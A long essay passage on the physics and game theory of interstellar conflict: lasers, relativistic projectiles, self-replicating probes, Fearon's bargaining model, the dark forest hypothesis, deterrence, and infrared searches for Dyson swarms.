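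Covering every place the habitat could have reached would take about 30 million shots from the 1,000 km emitter. At one second per shot, that would take only about a year, so such a gentle push would not be enough against this weapon. Changing the habitat's velocity by one kilometre per second would raise the time to about a million years per habitat, and Wiblin imagines billions of habitats. He quotes Millidge, who compares such an attack to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

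The number of shots needed is the same at any distance, because the uncertainty about the habitat's position and the width of the beam both grow in proportion to distance. But each shot needs much less power at short range. At 10 light years, the same emitter could produce an equally intense beam with less than half a per cent of one star's output. Civilisations around neighbouring stars could therefore bombard each other using far less power than civilisations in neighbouring galaxies would need.

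Dispersal makes a civilisation less efficient. Wiblin's defenders would have to extract the hydrogen from their stars and share it among habitats with their own fusion reactors, instead of simply building collectors around the stars. Minds spread over such distances would also take longer to exchange thoughts. Ćirković's compact, efficient city-state, which he considers the kind of civilisation most likely to be peaceful, would be an ideal target for a distant laser. He expects it to be nearly invisible from far away, which might protect it, but according to the review of Millidge's physics, a civilisation using a given amount of energy gives off the same waste heat however it arranges itself, so compactness alone would not hide it.

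### Projectiles that defenders can push aside

A projectile can carry sensors and small engines to follow a moving target. At a large fraction of the speed of light, it needs no explosive. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that each kilogram travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 megatons of TNT.

Projectiles travel more slowly than light, so defenders who see the launch have time to respond. If the projectile flies at speed v from a distance L, the warning time is

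(L / c) × (c / v − 1)

where c is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, a projectile from Andromeda would arrive about 278,000 years after the light of its launch. At 99%, the warning would fall to about 25,000 years. A projectile launched from only 10 light years away would give 13 months' warning at the lower speed and 37 days' at the higher one. The attacker would try to hide the launch, but Wiblin expects defenders to station sensors far outside their galaxy and to spread thin clouds of dust along the likely routes, which would make projectiles glow as they hit it.

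Defenders who found a projectile could push it off course without having to destroy it, by heating one side with a laser until the surface boiled off. Wiblin expects this to take far less energy than the launch did.

The review of Millidge's physics objects that the push would take a lot of energy. In its example, a projectile with a mass of a million tonnes approaches a target 100 km across at 90% of the speed of light. It would cover the last light-hour in 4,000 seconds. If the defenders had that long to act, they would have to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second to make it miss. The review estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in two months. But the projectile carries about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would have used more than a million times as much energy as the defenders.

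The defenders would have less time if they first saw the projectile when it was a light-hour away. The light would take an hour to reach them, and the projectile would arrive 400 seconds later. A laser beam fired immediately would reach it about 210 seconds before impact, so its push would have to be 19 times as strong. Even then, the attacker would have used about 60,000 times as much energy as the defenders.

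An attacker could send huge numbers of projectiles to overwhelm the lasers. The Sun gives off enough energy to launch one like that in the example every third of a second. But an equally powerful defender would have as much energy available and would need only a small fraction of it. Wiblin also recommends keeping hidden weapons for a counterattack. These would force an aggressor to disperse its own people before attacking, though they would not reduce the damage from a first strike.

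### Why an invader has to brake

To conquer a civilisation, an attacker has to send something that can stop when it arrives. Lasers and projectiles can destroy the civilisation, but they cannot take control of what it owned.

Stopping is difficult because space has no road or water to push against. A ship that brakes with rockets must bring the fuel with it, and whatever launches the ship must accelerate that fuel too. If the ship arrives at speed v and its exhaust leaves at speed u, its mass before braking, divided by its mass afterwards, is

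((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))^(c/2u)

An exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light is close to the best that nuclear fusion could provide. With that exhaust, a ship arriving at half the speed of light would have to start braking with a mass of 243 tonnes for every tonne it delivered. At 90% of the speed of light, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes.

These figures assume that lasers or other machines at home accelerate the ship. If the ship also had to use its own rockets to get up to speed, the two ratios would multiply, and the 243 tonnes would become about 59,000. Wiblin describes the equipment for slowing down as "basically the same amount again", which greatly understates the problem for such a ship.

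An invader could save fuel by travelling slowly. At a tenth of the speed of light, braking would take less than two tonnes of fuel for each tonne delivered, but the journey from Andromeda would last 25 million years. It could also brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge notes that this drag would produce heat and radiation in every direction, so the sail would reveal the fleet just as a rocket's exhaust would. He expects a large fleet to spend thousands of years slowing down in full view of the people it was about to attack.

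Wiblin adds that the ships would be complicated and fragile, and would face an enemy with all its industry intact. He thinks an invasion could succeed only late in a war, after beams and projectiles had badly weakened the defenders.

### Machines that build their own army

An invader would not need long supply lines if it could make everything it needed on arrival. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* identifies self-replicating probes as the only weapon able to overrun a galaxy from outside. Its figures come from an engineering study by Robert Freitas, in which a probe uses local material to launch ten copies of itself in 5,000 years. At that rate, one probe would have 100 billion descendants after 55,000 years if travel took no time. Travel would make conquest much slower. Probes crossing from the Milky Way to Andromeda at a tenth of the speed of light would take 25 million years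 to arrive and another 2 to 10 million to spread.

The same analysis concludes that the defenders would have to stop every probe, anywhere in a volume of about 14 million billion cubic light years, because a single survivor could start the process again. This would be true if nobody were watching from inside the galaxy. In an inhabited galaxy, a probe that got past the border would still have to mine an asteroid and build copies of itself for 5,000 years unnoticed. Wiblin expects defenders to hunt for such probes and thinks they could eliminate them.

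Defenders would have to be extremely thorough. Suppose an attacker sends a million probes and one in a thousand gets in unseen. If the defenders have a 99.9% chance of finding each of those 1,000 before it multiplies, the chance that at least one multiplies is about 63%.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* identifies the reliability of the attacker's probes as the weakest point of its scenario. Cosmic rays would corrupt a probe's memory many times during the journey unless it kept correcting the errors. If one copy in a thousand contained an uncorrected mistake, only about 37% of the probes would still match the original design after 1,000 generations. A mutant that kept copying itself but stopped fighting would have more resources for making copies, so its descendants might replace the army. Better error correction could prevent this, but without it the attacker might destroy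 its rival and still lose the galaxy to machines that no longer worked for it.

### Could an inefficient attack still pay?

Conquest could be worthwhile even if the defender has a large advantage. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman would not say which side he expected to win. He agreed that distance, and the damage a grain of dust does to anything travelling near the speed of light, seem to favour the defender. But a star releases its energy slowly over billions of years, and its owners may be unable to use it all at once to defend themselves. If an attack took a thousand years of one star's output and won another star for a billion years, the attacker would gain a million times the energy it had used.

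By the inequality at the start of this section, such an attack would be worth making even if its chance of success were only slightly better than one in a million. Impatience could change that. A civilisation that discounted the future by 1% a year would value a billion years of starlight at only about 100 years' worth, so it would not use a thousand years' worth to get it. Even if success were certain, it would have to discount the future by less than 0.1% a year for the attack to be worthwhile. Scorched earth on a larger scale than Ćirković had in mind could also deter an attack. Shulman suggested that if the defenders could drop their star into a black hole and quickly extract most of the energy, they could use it to fight and leave the attacker very little.

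Wiblin argues that even a civilisation that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy, because a war would use more resources than the civilisation could gain from it. He estimates neither amount, and Shulman's example shows how a patient attacker could reach the opposite conclusion.

Anders Sandberg expects the balance between attack and defence to vary with distance. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he describes Earth orbit as dangerous for everyone, because lasers, missiles and debris are so close to their targets. People on Mars would be much safer, because they would have months to move out of a missile's way. As civilisations learn to travel between stars, planetary systems may become easier to attack again. Sandberg calls the balance within a galaxy very unclear. He expects peace over the largest distances, because the expansion of the universe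 will eventually carry civilisations out of each other's reach.

Even for orbit, the one region of space that armed forces already use, experts disagree about whether the attacker has the advantage. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this advantage a misperception and warns that states which believe in it are driving one another into an arms race. Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance towards defence. Such networks use the same strategy as Millidge's scattered habitats, on a very small scale.

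All these predictions also depend on known physics being complete enough. An invader that could carry one end of a wormhole to its target would have no supply problem, and one that could hide a projectile's heat would deprive the defenders of warning. Other discoveries could equally help the defenders. Civilisations millions of years old may have made either kind of discovery, so the defender's advantage should be treated as likely rather than certain.

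### When one side is far ahead

Millidge assumes two equal sides, but the review of Millidge's physics is right that civilisations would normally be unequal. Ćirković cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so two civilisations that met would probably have started many millions of years apart. He exempts cases of "huge technological imbalance" from his own argument, and says they are possible when humans or their descendants meet aliens. The review's other objection, that assuming equal sides makes the result circular, is too harsh, because an attacker could in principle still have the advantage over an equal opponent.

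The usual example is the European conquest of the Americas. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca with fewer than 200 men, although Atahualpa had thousands of attendants with him and an army nearby. Steel, horses and guns only partly explain Pizarro's success. The Incas had just fought a civil war, smallpox had probably reached them before the Spaniards did, and many peoples the Incas had conquered sided with Pizarro. Hernán Cortés had likewise relied on tens of thousands of local allies to defeat the Aztecs.

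Neither man could have supplied a large army from Spain. They took food, treasure and soldiers from the places they invaded, much as a self-replicating probe would take metal from an asteroid. Distance gives a people less protection when invaders can get their supplies locally.

The defender's advantage is a ratio, so an attacker with enough energy can overcome it. Suppose an attacker must use a million times as much energy as the defender to win. If humanity devoted all the energy it uses to defence, the attacker would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is about a twenty-millionth of the Sun's output and a negligible share of the energy available to a Type III civilisation.

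Killing the inhabitants of a planet might take even less. The million-tonne projectile, carrying as much energy as a third of a second of sunlight, would hit Earth with more energy than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. Humanity could not deflect it, and the attacker could collect the planet's metal afterwards. Wiblin stresses that his reassuring conclusion does not apply to humans today, because nearly all of them live on one planet whose position anyone can predict.

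Distance still helps a young civilisation, which may catch up while the attackers are travelling. The Mapuche, for example, learned to fight on horseback and remained independent of Spain, and then of Chile, until the late nineteenth century. If a civilisation d light years away sends a fleet at half the speed of light as soon as it detects another's first radio signals, the signals take d years to arrive and the fleet takes 2d, so the younger civilisation has 3d years to prepare. If the younger civilisation's energy use grew by 2% a year, the rate that would take humanity to the Sun's output in about 1,540 years, a fleet from more than about 500 light years away might face a Type II civilisation on arrival. Only about one in 100,000 of the Milky Way's stars is closer than that.

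If technology has a ceiling, as Millidge assumes, the younger civilisation could also reach it in a tiny fraction of the time that initially separated the two. It would still have far fewer resources than an old civilisation with millions of stars, but the older one could attack only with what it had sent.

This protection disappears if the older civilisation doesn't wait for radio signals. Wiblin expects a Type III civilisation to have telescopes that could map Earth's surface from another galaxy, and Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a sign of life, for more than two billion years. An expanding civilisation might already have machines in the next system. It could then reach a young species within decades, long before that species had scattered its people or built lasers to defend them. An attacker that knew how quickly conquest would become harder might decide to strike early, even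 if it wanted nothing the young species had.

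## Conquest from fear: threats, first strikes and bargaining

A civilisation may attack a young neighbour to stop it from becoming dangerous, even if it wants nothing the neighbour has. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave three reasons why people without a government fight: gain, safety and reputation. Abundance might remove the wish for gain, and minds without evolved pride might not care about reputation. But a contented civilisation can still fear for its safety, because it has a great deal to lose.

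Satiable goals do not remove this fear. Suppose a civilisation already has 99.9% of what it could ever want, and thinks that war carries a 1% risk of its own destruction while leaving its neighbour alone carries a 2% risk. Winning would add almost nothing to what it has, but it attacks anyway because it thinks war is less likely to destroy it.

When no authority stands above two parties, one party's precautions may make the other less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Starships are an extreme case because they carry so much energy. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT. Two tonnes at that speed would match the energy of all the nuclear weapons on Earth, so even a probe built only to photograph planets would look much like a missile to anyone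 living on them.

Korhonen thinks the most dangerous neighbour might be one that can launch such probes but lives in a single planetary system, since a few impacts could kill nearly everyone there. Ćirković's city-state, which stays at home and does not want an empire, nearly fits this description.

### Why enemies should prefer a bargain

Fear does not fully explain war, because fighting wastes things both sides would like to keep. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why the two sides don't agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid the losses. Suppose two states want to divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

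More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A's chance of winning be p, and let war cost the two sides c_A and c_B. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon's argument is a reason to expect less fighting, but the strong may still take nearly everything from the weak. Suppose A is 99% sure to win a war, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 1% of the prize. Every bargain that both sides prefer to war then gives A at least 98% of the prize. B would be handing it over under threat, which is conquest even without fighting.

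Bargaining can fail when each side knows things the other does not. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Comparing their forces may not resolve the disagreement, because each state gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a secret weapon gives the enemy time to prepare for it. A state may also fight to show others how hard it is to subdue, as Fearon suggests Finland did against the Soviet Union. So even minds without pride could have a reason to care about reputation.

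Another obstacle is a prize that nobody can split, such as a throne. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war, because the side that gives way can usually accept something else in return. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that the two sides could draw lots for the throne, with odds that matched their chances of winning a war, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the loser might reject the result and fight anyway.

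Trust is therefore the deeper problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Traders who expect to meet again can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, but a gunslinger can't punish a betrayal that kills him.

No peaceful division of the prize is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as shares of the prize. Suppose whoever strikes first wins nine times out of ten, and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the prize. Each side then needs at least 0.8 of the prize to hold back, which is impossible because the two shares would total 1.6. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly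 in the advantage of attacking first, but until then they had lived at peace with the same weapons.

### A preventive war, step by step

Fearon considers preventive war, in which one side attacks because it expects to be weaker later, to be more common. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in this period and 1 in the next, or 2 altogether. A would win a war now with probability 0.9, but in the next period its chance will fall to 0.3. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. If A attacks now, it can expect

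0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7

If A waits, it can get at most this period's whole prize, worth 1. In the next period, B could win a war with probability 0.7, so fighting would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to B. B will accept no less than that, leaving A at most 0.4. Peace therefore gives A at most 1.4 in total, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

Both sides lose by fighting. B gets only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the war. If B could bind itself to leave A the whole prize now and 0.8 of it later, A would have 1.8 and B would have 0.2, so each would be better off by 0.1. But nothing would stop B from breaking the promise once it is strong, and A knows this. So A attacks even if it expects no invasion, because the peace it would later have to accept is so bad.

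The fall in A's power has to be large. If its chance of winning dropped only to 0.6, the best peace would be worth as much to A as war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to humans and AI systems. He expects bargains between them to be fragile, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly.

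A need not covet anything of B's. The prize could be A's own home, which A holds now and B might be able to take later. A's decision then depends on how likely B is to want it. If B turns out to be greedy with probability g, and otherwise leaves A alone, waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.4g + (1 − g) = 2 − 0.6g

so A is sure to attack if g is above 0.5. If A were 99% certain of winning now, at a cost to itself of only 0.01, it would attack if g were above 0.05. The greater A's present advantage, the less suspicion it needs.

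Even if the abundance premise is true of both civilisations, A may still attack B because it cannot be sure that B already has everything it will ever want.

### When the neighbours are light years apart

Distance makes trust harder. Korhonen estimates that if the Galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. A fleet travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive about 400 years after the events its planners observed. If the target's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would have reached more than 2,700 times its original level by then.

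The problem would be worse for a civilisation living in ships travelling close to the speed of light, because its clocks would run slowly compared with everyone else's. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) suggests that threats could emerge so quickly that such a civilisation would have a strong motive to hide, or to destroy potential enemies in advance.

Talking might do little to prevent attacks made out of fear. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that the difficulty of translating an alien language could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. They do not recommend a first strike. Even if both sides understood each other, a question and its answer would take 100 years to travel between planets 50 light years apart. The government that made a promise might be gone before the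 reply arrived, and no court could make its successors keep the promise. Baum and colleagues point out that one side might also spend decades preparing for contact before the other knew it existed.

### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin based the universe of *The Dark Forest* (2008) on these problems. The novel's argument assumes that survival is every civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. No civilisation can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful, and so on without end. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion. A weak civilisation may also overtake a strong one through a sudden "technological explosion". Each civilisation therefore behaves like an armed hunter in a dark forest, keeping silent and shooting anyone who gives away their position.

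The fixed supply of matter means resources are still scarce, but the argument that fear leads to conquest hardly depends on scarcity. A civilisation can have enough of everything and still attack if it suspects that another wants more.

However, suspicion justifies a strike only if striking is safer than doing nothing, which depends largely on whether one attack can kill everyone. It might if the victims all live on one planet, but probably not if they live in scattered habitats. Korhonen warns that a handful of survivors could be enough to make the attack fail. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 2% a year, there would be seven billion of them after about 715 years. (Korhonen gives roughly this figure for growth of 1%, which would take twice as long.) The attacker would then have turned a possibly friendly neighbour into an enemy with a reason for revenge.

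To prevent this, the attacker could leave machines in the system to hunt survivors for centuries. Such a long occupation would be conquest in the strict sense, unlike a strike that only destroys a planet and takes control of nothing. Korhonen notes that the occupation would also require far more resources and make the outcome of the attack much less certain.

The technological explosion is a problem for the attacker too, because its neighbour may advance while the fleet is travelling. If technology has a ceiling, an old civilisation near that ceiling has little reason to fear that a young one will overtake it, though the young one might still catch up.

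Liu's hunter also has to stay hidden after shooting. Korhonen suggests that advanced civilisations might set up decoys that imitate primitive ones to find out who attacks. A hunter could not easily tell these decoys from real primitive civilisations.

### Kent's noisy neighbours

The physicist Adrian Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, described how silence could spread without anyone reasoning like Liu's hunters. He wrote the paper in 2005, three years before the novel appeared. Inhabited planets are probably far apart and hard to find unless their inhabitants advertise themselves. If predators tend to destroy conspicuous species, most survivors will be inconspicuous. Some may have hidden on purpose, while others may never have cared to explore or may have taken a form that nobody recognised as life.

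Kent sees a difficulty with this idea because predators expose themselves when they attack. If a conspicuous planet suddenly falls silent, observers elsewhere may infer that a stronger species has attacked it. The attacker could try to make its victims appear to have destroyed themselves, but several such disasters in one region would arouse suspicion. However, if fear of exposure deterred every predator, noisy species would be safe and selection would no longer favour silence. Kent therefore expects a mixture of bold and cautious species, and claims only that selection may have made conspicuous ones much rarer. He admits that this may not be the most likely outcome.

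Kent also suggests that a frightened civilisation might attack a harmless neighbour because the neighbour's noise could attract predators to the area. Korhonen argues that destroying a civilisation that could never threaten the attacker would not make the attacker safer, but Kent thinks silencing a noisy one is arguably less dangerous than leaving it alone. That seems doubtful if sudden silence also attracts attention, though a civilisation could still reasonably take the risk.

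### Retaliation and unseen witnesses

The United States faced a choice like A's early in the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The United States did not carry out the plan, which Korhonen attributes partly to moral and political objections and partly to fear of retaliation, since losing even one city would have been a disaster.

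He thinks retaliation could also deter attacks between the stars. To escape punishment, an attacker would have to identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking any third party. If it is 95% sure of each of these, its chance of suffering a counterattack is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

and if it is 90% sure, the chance is 0.34. Judging by what seems to deter nuclear powers, Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything an attacker had might be enough to stop it.

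These figures are only illustrative. A frightened civilisation would also weigh the risk of punishment against the risk of leaving its neighbour alone, and it might think the second risk higher. Retaliation protects only those who can strike back, and a young species might have no time to arm itself if the attacker already had machines in the next system. Deterrence would not work on the three bored students from Sirius whom Kent imagines taking over Earth as a holiday project with borrowed laboratory equipment.

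In one respect, deterrence should work better between stars than on Earth. Nuclear missiles arrive within minutes, so states keep their own weapons on alert and risk starting a war by accident. Korhonen points out that when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, survivors can take their time preparing to retaliate.

Powell also argues that a state may prefer one war to maintaining deterrence forever. If guarding against a neighbour takes 1% of a civilisation's output, a million years of it will use up 10,000 years' worth. A war that used 1,000 years' worth would therefore save resources, but only if the civilisation could stop guarding afterwards. A civilisation that has found one neighbour has reason to suspect that there are others, and it would still have to defend itself against them.

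Unseen parties also complicate the decision to strike. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) examined 16 earlier treatments of this decision and found that ten assumed a fixed set of known players. In one of Dam's examples, an agent that wants only to survive has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If nobody else acts, an agent that strikes will be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods on average, compared with 1.91 for one that does nothing.

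If the agent thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is 44.5% or less, striking remains the better choice whatever else it believes. Above that, some beliefs favour restraint, such as the belief that somebody else will destroy the neighbour anyway, then help the agent if it held back but attack it if it struck. With 200 periods after the first, the limit falls from 44.5% to 3.9%, although this assumes that unseen helpers could make the agent almost perfectly safe.

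Dam's result weakens Liu's case for always shooting, since Liu's forest is full of hunters that nobody has seen. But it doesn't support peace, because unseen parties can undermine an argument for restraint in the same way.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) is more hopeful. It argues that if people discovered a civilisation nearby, many others would probably exist unseen, and something might be keeping them from attacking one another, so humanity would not need to strike first. This inference is reasonable, but how reassuring it is depends on why civilisations hold back. Fear of witnesses may protect weak species too, but if the only restraint is the difficulty of attacking over long distances, a close neighbour could still be dangerous.

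### Would humanity's descendants fear one another?

In 2018 Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve into many species, with different minds, politics and religions. They would distrust one another, have terrible weapons and live too far apart for any government to keep order among them. Torres says they would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" whenever they were not fighting, in a passage that Ćirković quotes in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*.

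Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who expect war without evolved aggression. Fearon's theory shows that minds that don't enjoy fighting could still have a reason to attack, but Torres's prediction of perpetual conflict needs much stronger support. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. Most states keep military secrets and answer to no world government, yet they are at peace with their neighbours most of the time.

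Preventive war also requires power to shift quickly. If all the settlers had reached the limits of technology, none of them would expect a rival to leap ahead. The fear of being overtaken should be strongest while civilisations are still developing rapidly, or when civilisations of very different ages first meet.

Ćirković also objects to Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy entire galaxies. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. This is a good reason to dismiss such weapons, but weapons that could destroy only a planet could be enough to make settlers live in fear of one another.

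His stronger objection is that staying on Earth would not avoid the danger. Humanity's descendants could become just as diverse there, and enemies could reach one another much more easily. If Torres were right about conflict in space, an Earth-bound species would also be an easy target for any hostile aliens. Fear can therefore be a reason for peaceful expansion, because a scattered people is harder to destroy and has less need to strike first. Its neighbours might still see the new settlements as a threat.

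### Proof of peaceful intentions

Fear would be a much weaker reason to attack if each side could prove what it wanted. In the example of A and B, if B had made keeping its promises a final goal, as Bostrom suggested, and could prove it, A could rely on getting 0.8 of the later prize and would have no reason to attack.

Two machine civilisations might go further and merge, replacing their separate decision-makers with a single one that pursued a weighted mixture of both their goals. In the example, A would insist on at least the 1.7 it could expect from war, and B on at least 0.1. Since the whole prize is worth 2, they would have 0.2 left to share, and neither would have a rival to fear.

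A civilisation's peaceful intentions would be hard to verify from a distance. It could transmit the complete program of a peaceful mind, but the receiver could not tell from the signal whether that program controlled the civilisation. Korhonen thinks little short of a physical visit could confirm what a distant civilisation said about itself. Inspectors travelling at half the speed of light would take 400 years to reach a neighbour 200 light years away, and the stronger side might decide not to wait that long. The inspectors' ship would also look like a weapon as it approached.

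Civilisations only a few light years apart might be able to prove their goals to each other if their decision-makers were machines that an inspector could examine. Humanity could not offer such proof, even to an inspector who had already arrived, because it has no single set of goals and no program to show.

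## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

Astronomers can look from Earth for the effects of a civilisation's expansion, although finding out what it wants would require travelling to it. So far they have found no galaxy that a civilisation has visibly rebuilt and no confirmed Dyson swarm. Ćirković counts this among his reasons for thinking that advanced civilisations stay small. How far it supports him depends on how thoroughly astronomers have looked and on what else could explain why they have found nothing.

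### The Fermi paradox

According to his colleagues, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, meaning aliens. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that since no aliens have colonised Earth, humanity is alone in the Galaxy. He reasoned that a civilisation could spread quickly by sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, with its colonies then doing the same. If the frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) gives a range of 1 million to 100 million years, which is still short compared with the roughly 10 billion years that the Galaxy's disc has existed.

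The argument also applies to other galaxies. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) point out that if settling a galaxy takes such a small part of its history, most galaxies should either contain no spacefaring species or be full of them. Astronomers can test this by looking for full ones.

Hart's inference also requires that people would have noticed any visitors. Haqq-Misra and Baum doubt this, because a probe between 1 and 10 metres across could be in the asteroid belt unnoticed. Energy use on the scale of a star or a galaxy would be much harder to miss.

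### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation that uses energy has to get rid of it as heat. If it surrounds a star with collectors at about room temperature, the collectors will dim the star's visible light and give off the energy they absorb as infrared radiation, most strongly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. Astronomers therefore look for stars and galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared, mostly using all-sky maps from NASA's WISE satellite.

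Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported seven candidates for partial Dyson swarms, all around small, cool stars called M dwarfs. Extra infrared made up between 7% and 17% of each candidate's total output. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the next *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each. A swarm would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so the infrared was coming from the galaxies.

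Four of the other five candidates probably have similar explanations. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of a background source near two of them and weaker evidence near a third. Radio observations had already traced the infrared emission from the fourth to an active galaxy. Only one of the original seven has no sign of contamination.

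The Hephaistos team had expected few such coincidences. It estimated that each star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a suitable galaxy. The team applied this figure only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at longer wavelengths, which gives between two and three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy lay behind them. For all 5 million stars, the same figure gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high because the project's other checks would have removed many of these cases. They still think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

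Five million stars are fewer than one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars, so many Type II civilisations could exist outside the sample. Searches for Type III civilisations cover many more stars, because one image can capture the light of an entire galaxy. Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with turning more than half of their starlight into it. One of these was Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and newborn stars. Dust is the main difficulty in all these searches because it also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared.

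Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, avoided having to decide what was dust. For each of 19,617 nearby galaxies, they treated all the infrared as possible waste heat and calculated the most there could be. If a fraction f of galaxies host a detectable civilisation, the chance that N galaxies include none is

(1 − f)ᴺ

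which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N, or about 1 in 6,500 for this sample. The limit is nearly as strict, at about 1 in 6,200, for civilisations that turn at least 21% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way into heat at room temperature.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object that this method assumes a typical amount of starlight for each galaxy instead of measuring it. It also leaves out galaxies whose colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation, although a Type III civilisation might have the same colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledged the second problem but found that including those galaxies hardly changed their limits.

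Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each one. To test the method, they added simulated waste heat from swarms to the real measurements. They could detect swarms that took as little as 4–5% of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies, but only those that took about 20% or more in dusty spirals. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without a swarm. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host swarms taking a quarter of the starlight.

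A civilisation could escape these surveys by giving off its heat at a much lower temperature. Curtis and colleagues cite a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for completely enclosed galaxies radiating at just above the temperature of empty space. The search covered about three million galaxies and found none like this, but it could not have detected a partly enclosed galaxy.

Even very large civilisations could escape all these searches. Curtis and colleagues imagine astronomers in the Large Magellanic Cloud using their method to look for humanity. These astronomers could confidently detect humanity only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years. A complete swarm around the Sun alone would be about ten times too faint.

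The galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are typically about 270 million light years away, so we see them as they were about 270 million years ago. If civilisations have been settling galaxies for billions of years, this delay makes little difference. But a galaxy that a civilisation began to fill 200 million years ago would still look untouched.

### Could restraint explain the empty sky?

Ćirković considers three kinds of explanation: humanity is alone, interstellar empires are impossible or have not had time to form, or aliens are already here and hiding. He dismisses the third as too speculative. He finds the first hard to believe beyond the Milky Way, because the visible universe contains about 100 billion galaxies. He thinks civilisations become compact city-states, which are hard to see because they are efficient. He compares them to a city with good street lamps, which sends little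 light into space.

The comparison is misleading, because a city-state civilisation that used all of its star's output would be as bright in the infrared as any other Dyson swarm at the same temperature. It would be hard to find because astronomers have examined so few stars and one star is a tiny part of a galaxy.

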